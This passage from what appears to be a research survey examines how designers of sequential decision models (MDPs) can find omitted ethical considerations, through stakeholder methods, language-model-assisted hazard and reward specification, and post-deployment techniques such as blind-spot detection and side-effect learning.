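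No one took part as a pedestrian, so the engineers had to imagine what pedestrians value. One participant said that people "might surprise you" if you actually asked them.

### From a value to a requirement

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed a hierarchy for making values concrete, which Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, apply to self-driving cars. At the top is a value. Below it are norms, which say what respecting the value would involve, and below each norm are design requirements that engineers can implement. A designer could carry the hierarchy over to the power plant by treating changes to the model as the requirements:

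| Value | Norm | States | Rewards or actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warn people who depend on medical equipment before a cut | Medical equipment in the neighbourhood; whether residents have had a warning | An action for sending warnings; a penalty for cuts without one |
| Fairness | Don't cut the same neighbourhood twice in a row | Neighbourhood cut last | A penalty for a repeat, or a rule against it |
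| Privacy | Don't collect the names of people who are ill | Only YES or NO for each neighbourhood | No change |

Respecting health and fairness adds factors to this model, while respecting privacy limits how detailed one of those factors may be. A designer who considered the values one at a time might add a register of patients in the first row and not discover the privacy problem until the third.

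Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, worked through the early stages of this process for autoELF, a driverless family car that can carry children or elderly people unaccompanied. Their earlier analysis had considered only passengers. When they listed stakeholders systematically, they added several more, including family members who order rides for others, control-room operators and the car's developers. They then noted which values each function of the car would support or damage.

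One function lets the car stop only where it is safe to get out. This supports safety and accessibility, but a passenger may feel trapped while the car looks for a place to stop. In an MDP, the designer might add a state factor for how long a passenger has been waiting to get out. Another function prevents children from changing the destination. Graubohm and colleagues observe that this mostly satisfies the parents' values, while the children lose freedom. In another of their examples, passengers' worries about privacy lead to a requirement that the car delete their health data after the ride.

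The design team did all of this without consulting anyone outside it and had yet to interview stakeholders. Graubohm and colleagues say that a car meant for the market would need outside expertise. Their experience suggests that a team can find some new considerations just by asking who else is involved, but it can't show whether passengers would agree with the list.

The standard IEEE 7000 turns this kind of work into a formal process for organisations. IEEE (2021), the engineering association that published it, describes it as a way to include ethical values from the first concept of a system through its development. It is for systems in general, not for decision models in particular. An organisation that follows it works through four main processes:

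1. Describe how the system will operate and explore the context in which people will use it.
2. Elicit values from selected stakeholders and rank them.
3. Derive ethical requirements from the ranked values.
4. Design the system with attention to the risk that it will fail to meet those requirements.

Another process covers transparency throughout. The central idea is that anyone can trace a value from the people who raised it to a feature of the design. For an MDP, every ethical state factor and reward attribute would then have a record of the value behind it. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) reissued the document as an international standard.

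The reported applications come mainly from people close to the standard. For *A Telemedicine Case Study for the early phases of Value based Engineering*, Spiekermann, Winkler and Bednar (2019) worked from mid-2018 to early 2019 with a start-up that planned to offer medical consultations by video chat in Austria. A related article, *Value based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, discloses that its lead author co-chaired the standardisation and wrote most of the first draft, and that the case study was meant to support the standardisation. The case study is therefore not an independent test, because the people who ran it wanted the method to succeed.

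Another case is Yoma, a UNICEF platform for young people. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) uses it to illustrate how the method can influence a developer's plans as much as ordinary technical requirements do. The article also warns that an organisation may have to give up a preferred supplier that won't open its systems to inspection, and may even have to build a component itself. The power plant's operator would face a similar choice if it bought demand forecasts from a company that refused to reveal how the forecasts treat poor neighbourhoods.

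None of these cases involves an MDP, and as with the hazard lists, the designer would still have to translate each requirement into the model.

### Looking for conflicts on purpose

People asked about their values in the abstract tend to answer with words like "safety" and "privacy", which don't tell a designer what to put into a state. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose showing people concrete situations in which values conflict. They developed the approach for automated vehicles and other traffic agents, using a model from game theory in which each agent has goals, beliefs and possible actions. A conflict arises when none of an agent's options is clearly best for achieving its goals, given what it believes.

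Designers make rough assumptions about what stakeholders value. They build a simple model of how the vehicle interacts with other people, and use simulation or a systematic search of the possible states to find scenarios with conflicts. They then discuss these scenarios with stakeholders, correct the model and repeat the process. Rakow and colleagues recommend describing who is responsible for what with diagrams based on the same theory of accidents as STPA.

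Rakow and colleagues' main example is a car that may frighten cyclists when it overtakes them, even at a legal distance. The designers start by giving cyclists' comfort little weight, so that the search produces many uncomfortable situations. They show these to cyclists and vary the lighting and the road surface. The cyclists might explain that the car splashes them on a wet road, is too loud or blocks their view. Rakow and colleagues offer this as an illustration and report no trial with real cyclists. Still, it comes closer than anything else in value sensitive design to a procedure for finding state factors, because it turns "comfort" into factors such as "wet road" that can go straight into a model.

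They also suggest three types of remedy. The designers can improve the car's beliefs, for example by enabling it to detect when a cyclist is uncomfortable. They can also change its behaviour by ruling out close overtaking, or change its goals by giving less weight to travel time. In an MDP, these roughly correspond to changing the states or observations, the actions, and the rewards, respectively.

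Rakow and colleagues extend the idea of an operational design domain to limit what the car may decide by itself. An operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, under which a manufacturer considers an automated vehicle safe to operate. A value-aligned operational design domain also specifies which goals the car may trade against each other, how they rank, and when it must hand the decision to somebody else.

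In their example, the car is on a highway and may choose among reducing emissions, saving time and helping traffic flow smoothly, none of which ranks above the others. The car may enter this domain only if it doesn't plan to leave the highway within the next 60 seconds. The driver has agreed to a trip up to 20% longer than usual. If the car is at least 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is at least 70% confident that it must leave the highway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

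A designer could represent asking the driver as an action in an MDP, with state factors for the expected delay and the time until the exit. The purpose of the trip may matter too. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), a summary for general readers by the same researchers, gives the example of a passenger on the way to an important meeting, who may put punctuality before saving fuel. On a leisure trip, saving fuel may come first.

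Rakow and colleagues hope that these domains will also guide a car in situations that nobody foresaw. This seems optimistic, because the car can hand over control only when it detects that a condition no longer holds. If the designers never thought of splashing, no condition will cover puddles, and the car will drive past the cyclist as it would in normal traffic. Rakow and colleagues do propose logging what the car does and letting people report problems afterwards, but they acknowledge that the log may lack the detail needed to explain a complaint. If the log contains only distance and speed, a cyclist's report of being splashed will look like a complaint about an ordinary overtake.

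They also leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One suggestion is a rule such as putting the environment before efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. An MDP could represent that rule only if its states recorded how far the car had driven under each priority, much as the power plant needs a record of earlier cuts to share them fairly.

### Who gets a say?

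Consulting stakeholders helps only if the right people take part. Suppose that one household in 500 includes someone who depends on a ventilator. If the plant's designers interview 30 households at random, they have about a 6% chance of reaching one of these households. For a 95% chance, they would need about 1,500 interviews. It would be much easier to ask a nurse who visits patients at home, but the designers would have to think of doing so. Some stakeholders can't be interviewed, such as infants, animals and people who will move to the area in ten years. They can be represented only if somebody speaks for them or a language model plays their part.

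Friedman and colleagues reply that designers must justify including the people a system affects most, and that their reasons for leaving others out can matter just as much. They add the motto "progress, not perfection". This fairly answers anyone who demands a complete list, but like a Reward Report, it doesn't help people nobody has thought of, such as the patient from another town.

A model can also specify explicitly who counts morally. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, brings the philosophical notion of a moral community, roughly those who are owed moral consideration, into sequential decision models. A designer who has to specify this community can at least notice if it leaves out a group such as cyclists.

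Critics also object that value sensitive design has no moral theory of its own, so designers can collect everyone's values and still not know which should prevail. Some of the values may even be objectionable. For example, the residents of neighbourhood A might sincerely want every power cut to fall on neighbourhood B. Friedman and colleagues accept that it isn't obvious how to balance competing values, and claim only that their method helps designers deal with the tensions constructively. Their definition of a value emphasises morality, which gives a designer some grounds for refusing A's request, but no way to decide how much lost electricity a fair distribution is worth.

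Other defenders try to leave fewer conflicts to settle. Umbrello and Yampolskiy argue that transparency is valuable mainly as a means to ends such as safety and trust, so designers can restrict it where it would expose private data. Graubohm and colleagues would let each family choose how closely it monitors the inside of its car. This respects differences between families, but parents will probably decide how closely their children are monitored. Similarly, the driver in the highway example decides how much delay is acceptable, though the decision also affects the people who breathe the exhaust.

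Designers can also check whether a disagreement about values changes what the agent should do. Take the pedestrian with a 20% chance of stepping out, and suppose that the car can keep its speed, slow down or stop. These costs are invented:

| Action | Cost to passengers | Cost to the pedestrian if he steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 | 20 |
| Slow down | 1 | 4 |
| Stop | 3 | 0 |

Let $w$ be the weight of the pedestrian's costs relative to the passengers'. The expected cost is $0.2 \times 20w = 4w$ for keeping speed, $1 + 0.8w$ for slowing down and 3 for stopping. Slowing down is best for any $w$ between about 0.31 and 2.5. Two stakeholders could therefore disagree by a factor of almost eight about how much the pedestrian matters and still both want the car to slow down.

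If a pedestrians' association insisted on a weight of 3, the car would have to stop, and the designer could no longer avoid the choice.

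## Can language models propose the missing considerations?

Interviewing stakeholders takes time, and some can't be interviewed. A language model can list dozens of stakeholders and possible harms in minutes, and it can play the part of an absent stakeholder. Researchers have tried using language models this way for reward functions, and those results apply directly to MDPs. The other evidence comes from hazard analysis of cars and factories and from machine learning products in general, so designers of decision models can use it only by analogy.

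### From a conversation to a reward function

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, describes EARS, a method for tasks where letting an agent learn by trial and error is expensive or dangerous. The designer supplies a short description of the task and code that describes everything the agent can observe.

In the first stage, one language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. Their conversation follows a fixed script:

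1. They list objectives that people might have.
2. They keep the objectives that the agent's observations can measure.
3. They write a small program for each remaining objective. This program is a reward feature, $\phi_i$, which gives a number for each step. They also guess the lowest and highest total that the feature could reach over a whole run.

The second stage finds a weight $w_i$ for each feature, so that the reward function is

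$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a,s')$$

EARS learns the weights by asking for preferences between imagined runs, which are sets of feature totals drawn at random from the guessed ranges. The two runs in a pair differ in at most two features, so they are easier to compare. Suppose the power plant has one feature for money spent and one for hours of outage. If a person would rather the plant spend an extra €2,000 than leave a neighbourhood without power for four hours, an hour of outage must count for more than €500. If they wouldn't spend €2,000 to avoid a single hour, an hour must count for less than €2,000. EARS next picks a pair for which the preferred run varies most among the weights that still fit the answers. If the answers may contain mistakes, it looks for the weights that make the answers most probable.

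Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested EARS on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of self-driving cars on a highway. They gave each task two "true" reward functions for EARS to recover, and scored a learned reward function by how well its ranking of 500 simulated runs matched the true ranking. A score of 1 means the two rankings are identical, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and 0.8 means about 90% of pairs of runs are in the right order.

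In the version that would be easiest to use in practice, a language model also answers the preference questions, guided by a description that a careful stakeholder might write. The baseline was a single prompt that gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward function directly. These are the scores for four of the six reward functions:

| True reward function | Single prompt | EARS |
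|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: limit severe illness, strict rules and changes of rules | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Insulin: protect the patient's health and use little insulin | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Insulin: spend as little as possible while keeping the patient alive | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Highway: maximise average speed | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Each score is an average of only three runs, and some varied widely between runs. Both methods did poorly on the other two reward functions. One added a penalty for tightening pandemic rules when few people are infected, and the other combined highway speed with safe distances and smooth driving. Even with a far more detailed description, written by a model that had seen the true reward function, EARS scored only 0.32 and 0.20.

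EARS scored 0.73 on the same pandemic task when the true reward function supplied the answers to the preference questions. This suggests that the language models had proposed adequate features but weighed them badly. The comparison probably overstates how well EARS performs, because the researchers fitted the simulated answers to the same 500 runs that they used for scoring. The features do seem to help. When EARS used the raw observations instead, its scores on the insulin tasks fell from 0.74 and 0.71 to 0.44 and 0.07. No human answered any of the questions, so it is unclear whether stakeholders could make sense of imagined runs, some of which are physically impossible.

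### Objectives that the agent can't observe

The second step of the script is the main weakness for a designer looking for omitted scenarios. Suppose the model playing the stakeholder proposes that the plant should spare people on ventilators. The plant observes prices, demands, fulfilment and surplus power, none of which can measure that objective, so the models drop it and leave no trace of it in the finished reward function.

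This makes sense for EARS's own purpose, because an agent can't act on something it never observes. But EARS has no step for extending the observation space the designer supplies. The experiments could not show how much this limitation matters, because the true reward functions used only quantities the simulators already tracked.

A high score also doesn't mean the reward function is ethical. The second insulin objective allows high blood sugar if treating it would cost more than it saves in hospital fees, provided the patient survives. EARS scored 0.89 for reproducing that objective.

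A designer could save every objective that the models drop and ask what the agent would have to observe to measure it. For the ventilators, this might be the yes-or-no factor for each neighbourhood. This change to the procedure is untested, but it would take little effort because the models already produce the discarded objectives.

### Plausible hazards and correct ones

Safety engineers began experimenting with language models in 2023. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) proposed "co-hazard analysis", in which analysts ask a model whether some condition could contribute to a hazard, then decide what to keep. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reported an STPA in which ChatGPT looked for ways each of 38 control actions could be unsafe. Its answers were more pertinent with prompts written for STPA, but it correctly identified more unsafe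 control actions with general prompts. A designer worried about omissions might therefore start with general prompts.

*Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared an expert's HAZOP worksheet with those of four models, which each carried out the whole HAZOP from the same piping diagram. All four models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid, so similarity to an expert's worksheet is a poor guide to whether the content is right.

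The cheapest model cost about one cent per worksheet, so nearly all the expense is in checking the scenarios. If an engineer needs ten minutes to judge each one (an invented figure), finding a valid scenario takes between 27 and 53 minutes. That may be worth the time for a distinction nobody had thought of, but a valid scenario isn't necessarily new to the team. The four models included GPT-4o, which is now old, so current models may well do better.

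*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5, on real cases from the car industry. In all 3,000 cases in its collection, a car produces driving force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the hazardous event and say who was at risk, then rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. In an MDP, they would roughly correspond to rewards, probabilities and available actions.

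With three worked examples in the prompt, the models scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. These scores are less impressive because the input already listed the other road users and whether the car had a driver. The best score for describing the hazardous event was 0.20. Wu and colleagues say the models generally described the event well, which seems inconsistent with such a low score.

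They found that the models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one case, the expert described a car on a downhill road hitting a vehicle 33 metres ahead, while the model described a car on a straight road hitting the vehicle in front. The model dropped the distance, which was in the input. The slope doesn't appear in the printed input, so the expert seems to have added it. A designer looking for missing state factors needs additions like the slope.

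The models were worse at rating the risks. Their best score for the overall safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives each level equal weight. A simple set of fixed rules rated severity better than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and avoidability better than 13. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering increased the share of cases that they wrongly rated as needing no special safety requirements, a dangerous error, from 14.9% to 41%.

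This fits the pandemic result from EARS, where the proposed features were better than the weights. For now, a designer has more reason to use a language model to suggest scenarios than to set penalties and probabilities.

### Getting past familiar concerns

Earlier tools for anticipating harms took two approaches. AHA! used a language model to write short stories about how a product could hurt people, and Farsight showed developers news reports about similar products. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, found that simple prompts tend to produce generic stories, often only about race and gender. They wanted stories that would hold the attention of developers who don't consider ethics part of their job, so they built a longer procedure:

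1. Start from a fixed list of harm types, and have a language model list stakeholders, including surprising ones.
2. Write a story for every combination of harm and stakeholder.
3. Rewrite the stories, using the first versions as examples of what to avoid.
4. Sort the results into ten clusters and draw from the five smallest, where unusual stories are most likely to be.
5. Make the stories more concrete and pick the two most severe.

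One of the resulting stories is about software that schedules elevator maintenance. Only one employee uses a building's accessible elevator, so the software treats it as unimportant and delays its repairs until it breaks down with him inside. In decision-model terms, the software uses the same state for an elevator that few people need and an elevator that one person can't do without. The language model produced an ethical distinction that the maintenance task would not have called for.

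Nahar and colleagues then asked 29 practitioners to look for harms in their own projects, first without stories and then with two stories generated by either a simple prompt or the longer procedure.

| Stories in the second task | Minutes spent, first task | Minutes spent, second task | New categories of harm in second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a simple prompt | 7.5 | 8.3 | 0.31 |
| From the longer procedure | 5.4 | 16.6 | 1.38 |

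Everyone worked without stories first, so practice or fatigue may have affected the second task. This applies equally to both groups, so the difference between them is good evidence that the kind of story matters. The difference is weaker evidence about the quality of what people found, because the researchers counted categories and did not check whether the harms were realistic. Some participants found the stories far-fetched, and in a separate evaluation 89% of the stories from the longer procedure counted as relevant, compared with 98% of the simple ones.

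An MDP designer would want to change some of these steps. The fixed list covered harms such as stereotyping and unequal access to opportunities, so the power plant would need another list that included illness and cold. A designer looking for candidate state factors should also keep all the stories, since a mild harm that happens every evening can add up to more than a rare disaster. Picking only the two most severe makes sense for persuading a reluctant developer.

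### Dividing the work between people and models

*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, by the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a tool the institute built to divide hazard analysis between an engineer and a language model. The engineer first corrects the model's description of what the system should do. The model then proposes hazards under standard headings, and the engineer removes duplicates and irrelevant entries. In a limited test on a manufacturing case, the institute found that a structured workflow of this kind produced a better list of hazards than an ordinary language model and took experts less time than a workshop. The workflow still missed hazards that experts working alone would have included.

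That result is a reason not to replace the workshop with a language model. A team could hold its own discussion first and read the model's list afterwards, which would also show how much the model added. If the team reads the list first, its members may spend the session editing it and never think of the clinic in neighbourhood B.

Software can also make a language model's search more systematic. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for STPA that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of error. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't accidentally skip one. For the power plant's three kinds of action, this would produce the same 12 questions that an analyst would ask without the tool. However, the tool can't create entries for actions that are missing from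 the control structure, and the language model also writes the list of losses.

The tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but a long list can repeat the same hazard in different words. Tetteh and colleagues compared the output of different models and found 43 to 61 percentage points more agreement when they matched items by meaning than when they matched them by shared words. A designer who asks three models for hazards should therefore merge the paraphrases before concluding that each model has added something new.

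### Speaking for people who aren't there

Some researchers go further and use language models to stand in for the people affected. *Who Sees the Risk?* (2025) uses a model to generate stakeholders and predict which risks each would see, but acknowledges that these stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026), which covers surveys of security experts, warns against treating a model's answers as a consensus or as the views of a population.

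*ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2025) argues that language models alone can't capture stakeholders' lived experience, so it collects judgements from both people and a model. Participants read short scenarios about biased systems for diagnosis or hiring and say which harms might follow. ECHO starts from biases in data and modelling, so it suits predictive systems better than a hand-written MDP.

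The objection is strongest where the missing fact is local or private. A language model's answer about power cuts will very probably include ventilators, because people have written so much about them. But someone would have to tell the model that the clinic in neighbourhood B treats patients from another town on Thursdays. The designer also can't learn from the model whether the woman on a ventilator would rather risk an outage than have the utility know she is ill. A model playing her could give a fluent answer, and the designer might then see no reason to ask her.

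But many designers will consult nobody, and a list from a language model is clearly better than that. A model can also help designers find the right people to consult. For example, a designer could ask it who would know which homes depend on powered equipment. Its answer could include home-care nurses, whom the designer would never have thought of calling.

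## How can missed scenarios be found after the model is built?

A team will miss some scenarios no matter how many people it interviews or lists it reads. Nashed and colleagues warned that most of these gaps appear only in deployment, when someone may already have been harmed. Designers can still check a policy before deploying it, and they can learn more from a supervisor's reactions or a limited trial.

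### Checks on a finished policy

The simplest check is to choose some states, particularly ones where rewards conflict, and look up what the policy does in them. For example, the power plant's designer could pick a state in which demand slightly exceeds capacity and see whether the plant raises the price or cuts off somebody's power. The ten-neighbourhood model has about 181 million states, so the designer can inspect only a tiny sample. The designer will also tend to pick states that already seemed worrying.

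A more methodical check is to calculate how likely the policy is to reach a bad state. Let $p_t(s)$ be the probability of reaching one within $t$ steps from state $s$. It is 1 if $s$ is itself bad. Otherwise $p_0(s)=0$ and

$$p_t(s) = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,p_{t-1}(s')$$

Nashed and colleagues suggest calculating the chance that a given neighbourhood loses power during the next year. If the chance is 1% each week, independently of other weeks, it is 41% over a year. They warn that people have poor intuitions about likelihoods, so a designer may accept 1% a week and be shocked by 41% a year. If the model contains no patients, the designer can't count "a patient on a ventilator has no power" as a bad state.

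The transition probabilities may be wrong too, so designers can test a policy under several sets of them. In the first power plant example, raising the price was worth 38.6 and cutting off a neighbourhood was worth 38, given an 80% chance that the higher price would reduce demand. If that chance is $q$ and the values of the later states stay the same, raising the price is worth

$$-1 + 0.9\,\big(50q + 20(1-q)\big) = 17 + 27q$$

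This falls below 38 once $q$ is less than about 78%, so an error of three percentage points would change the best action. That is a good reason to collect more data on how customers react to prices. But this test changes only the probabilities of moving between states the designer has already listed.

Adaptive stress testing automates the search for failures. Aerospace researchers developed it in the 2010s to test a collision avoidance system for aircraft. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, the algorithm maximises

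$$\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid s_t) \quad \text{subject to the run ending in failure}$$

Suppose the plant fails if any outage lasts more than eight hours. This could happen after three surges in demand, each with a probability of 10%, or after a heatwave (1%) followed by a generator fault (2%). The three surges have a joint probability of 0.1%, compared with 0.02% for the other sequence, so the algorithm would favour the surges. This search is more efficient than simulating thousands of ordinary evenings, and more thorough than RL-STPA's tests at a few chosen wind speeds. But the designer still defines the disturbances and what counts as a failure.

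If the simulator contains only the factors in the model, none of these checks can reveal a factor that nobody thought of. A simulated neighbourhood without patients will never have a medical emergency, however many evenings the designer simulates. Having other people build the simulator from a broader description of the town would probably help, because they might include something the model's designer left out.

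### Finding an agent's blind spots

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learned in a simulator lacking something found in the real world. In one example, a self-driving car learned in a simulator with no ambulances. On a real road, it keeps driving when it should pull over for an ambulance, because it treats streets with and without one as the same state. More training in the same simulator would not separate these merged states.

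Let $A(w,a)$ be 1 if action $a$ is unacceptable in the real situation $w$, and 0 otherwise. A state $s$ is a blind spot if the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the situations that the state merges:

$$\exists\, w \in s: \quad A(w,\pi(s)) = 1$$

One valid objection therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but a state may still be one after any number of approvals. If 2% of the plant's cuts affect somebody on a ventilator, a supervisor who watches 50 cuts has a 36% chance of seeing none that do.

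The method has four steps:

1. A person either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects it.
2. An algorithm combines the conflicting feedback on each state and estimates whether the state is a blind spot.
3. A classifier extends these estimates to states that did not come up.
4. When the agent is in use, it asks for help wherever the classifier predicts a blind spot.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested this on two simple video games with simulated supervisors. In their version of Flappy Bird, a bird has to fly between pipes and should stay low near copper ones, but the agent can't see what the pipes are made of. These are the results with a lenient supervisor, who objects only to serious mistakes:

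| How the agent decides when to ask for help | Reward | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −316.17 | 0% |
| Learned from corrections | −125.44 | 14% |
| Learned from demonstrations, counting every difference as a possible mistake | −186.46 | 23% |
| Learned from demonstrations, after the supervisor reviewed the differences | −373.46 | 5% |

The agent did best when it learned from corrections, but still far worse than one that always asked. When it learned from reviewed demonstrations, it did even worse than an agent that never asked. The demonstrator flew low from the start, so the data contained little about flying high near copper pipes, and the review marked the early differences as harmless. Similarly, if an experienced dispatcher never leaves a neighbourhood without power for more than four hours, demonstrations will contain nothing about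 longer outages.

Demonstrations can reveal missed scenarios without putting stakeholders at risk, because the person does the job and the agent can't hurt anyone. The plant's designers could run the policy alongside the dispatcher for a year and compare its recommendations with what the dispatcher did. To collect corrections, they would have to let the policy act and rely on the dispatcher to intervene in time. It would be sensible to start with demonstrations, then collect corrections for cuts that the dispatcher can quickly reverse.

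To generalise, the classifier also needs blind spots to correlate with something the agent observes, which may not be the case for ethical distinctions. An ambulance is larger than most cars, so vehicle size is a clue, but homes with ventilators may be undetectable from a neighbourhood's total demand.

Even when the method works, it finds the state but not the missing factor. *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) goes further and infers from an agent's behaviour which features the agent can't see. In one test, its method correctly inferred that the agent could not distinguish red from green, and could also estimate which colour the agent was assuming. But when 30% of the agent's actions were random, a version that did not account for noise inferred blind spots that did not exist. The observer also needs a list of features that the agent might be missing, so somebody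 must already have thought of the factor.

### Learning from side effects

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that occurs in addition to the intended ones. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) collect real cases in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The problem emerged only after the product was on sale in Asia, which suggests that designers should ask how their users' homes and habits differ from their own. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls that would not move, until developers added the knowledge that a car can startle the birds by edging forward.

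Side effects that don't interfere with the task are usually the hardest to identify in advance. For example, a vacuum cleaner can frighten the dog and still pass its cleaning test. To give researchers more realistic cases, Saisubramanian and colleagues started a public repository, Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, which records the setting, effect, place and date of each incident. Designers could use it as a checklist. It draws on news articles and scientific reports, so it probably contains more striking accidents than less noticeable, repeated harms.

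Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, propose a way to correct an MDP after deployment. In their main example, a robot pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible and dirties a rug. The robot collects feedback on its actions, learns a penalty function for the side effect, and then computes a new policy. The penalty stays separate from the task reward. The robot prioritizes the task and reduces side effects only within a "slack", the amount of task reward the user is willing to give up.

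To find the smallest slack that avoids the side effect altogether, the designer solves the MDP twice, once as it is and once without the actions that cause the side effect. The slack is the difference between the two values at the starting state $s_0$:

$$\delta = \big|V^{*}(s_0) - \hat{V}^{*}(s_0)\big|$$

If crossing the rug takes 10 seconds and going around it takes 12, the slack is 2 seconds (ignoring discounting). If the rug covers the whole floor, the second problem has no solution and the slack is infinite. In the first case, the user only has to decide whether a clean rug is worth a 2-second delay, without having to express the harm of a dirty rug in seconds.

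Saisubramanian and colleagues intend this approach for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic. It would be wrong for protecting patients on ventilators, because the plant would put cheap power first and protect them only as far as the slack allowed.

The method was tested on simulated box-pushing and on a car that could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles. Corrections required the least feedback. Asking about randomly chosen actions also greatly reduced side effects after 500 answers. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but even a large number of them did not always minimize side effects.

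In another experiment, they removed the type of floor surface from the information available to the box-pushing robot, and puddles and pedestrians from the information available to the car. A designer might well have left these factors out, since none of them affects the task. Learning suffered in both cases. The car could relate the feedback only to its speed, so a complaint about splashing somebody seemed to contradict approval of driving fast on a dry road. The method can therefore supply a missing reward attribute only if the states already contain the factors that attribute depends on.

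For agents that lack these factors, Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest changing the environment. The agent shows a person examples of its planned behaviour. The person estimates the side effects and picks a change, such as rolling up the rug, that reduces them most after subtracting the effort or expense of making it. The agent then replans, and the change stays only if the side effects decrease and the agent can still do its job well enough. The electricity company could likewise give batteries to people on ventilators. The plant would need no new state factor and no register of patients, but the company would still have to know that these patients exist and find them.

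### Inconsistent feedback as a clue

Contradictory feedback is a problem for an algorithm that learns penalties, but it can also reveal that a factor is missing from the model. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses such feedback to extend the state space automatically. In its example, a robot delivering packages on a campus can leave the action at a door or crosswalk to a person, ask for approval, act under supervision or act alone. If its supervisor approves half its attempts to open a closed door and rejects the other half, the supervisor is probably considering something that the robot's state leaves out, such as the weight of the door.

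The robot has access to more features than its planning model uses. The algorithm looks for a state and action that have come up often enough but for which it can't confidently predict the supervisor's response. It then searches the unused features for those most strongly correlated with the responses, and trains a new predictor that includes them. If the new predictor does sufficiently better on unseen data, the algorithm adds the features to the state.

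In the simulation, the robot initially considered only the traffic at crosswalks and whether doors were open. The supervisor also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they needed a push or a pull. 5% of the supervisor's responses were random. Basich and colleagues also added misleading features, such as door colour, which always matched door size in one building. The algorithm added the features that the supervisor used and ignored the misleading ones. When deliveries varied, the robot learned to choose the most cost-effective level of human involvement in nearly all states, while a robot with a fixed state space barely improved. When the robot always made the same delivery, it met only one crosswalk and never discovered that visibility mattered. A limited trial can therefore miss a factor that doesn't vary enough during it.

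*Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement*, a revised version by Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, includes a proof that the process eventually leaves no state with unpredictable feedback. The proof requires, among other things, that the supervisor responds consistently enough, that every state and action keeps recurring, and that the robot has access to every feature the supervisor uses. The last condition is the hardest to meet for ethical factors. If the dispatcher rejects a cut after a phone call from a nurse, no sensor at the plant records the reason. The designer could still learn from the inconsistency by asking the dispatcher why two apparently identical cuts got different answers.

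Rare scenarios can also be missed because the few rejections they cause look like mistakes. Suppose the plant always proposes cutting off neighbourhood B, and the dispatcher rejects this only if B has homes with medical equipment and A doesn't. When each neighbourhood has a 20% chance of containing such homes, the dispatcher rejects 16% of the cuts, which should attract attention. If the chance is 2%, the dispatcher rejects just under 2%. An algorithm set to allow for 5% random responses would treat these rejections as mistakes. For ethical purposes, it would be better to ask about every rejection, or at least about those where the supervisor says somebody could have been hurt.

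The method also depends on the supervisor noticing what is ethically relevant. A dispatcher who has never thought about ventilators will approve every cut to B, so the feedback will contain no inconsistency that could reveal the missed scenario.

### Corrections that the reward can't explain

A person can also correct a robot by physically moving it. Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and its owner pushes the arm aside. If the reward function contains only the length of the path and the distance from the table, these features may not explain the push. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) propose in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* that the robot then ask for data about the missing feature. The person guides the arm from directly above the laptop, where the feature is strong, to a place where it is weak. A neural network learns to output a number that falls along this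 path, and the robot adds that number to the reward function.

They tested this on a robot arm with seven joints and in a user study with a simulated robot. The method required less data than learning the reward from demonstrations of the whole task, and the resulting reward generalised better. The longer paper *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to let people teach several features one at a time and then combine them into a reward.

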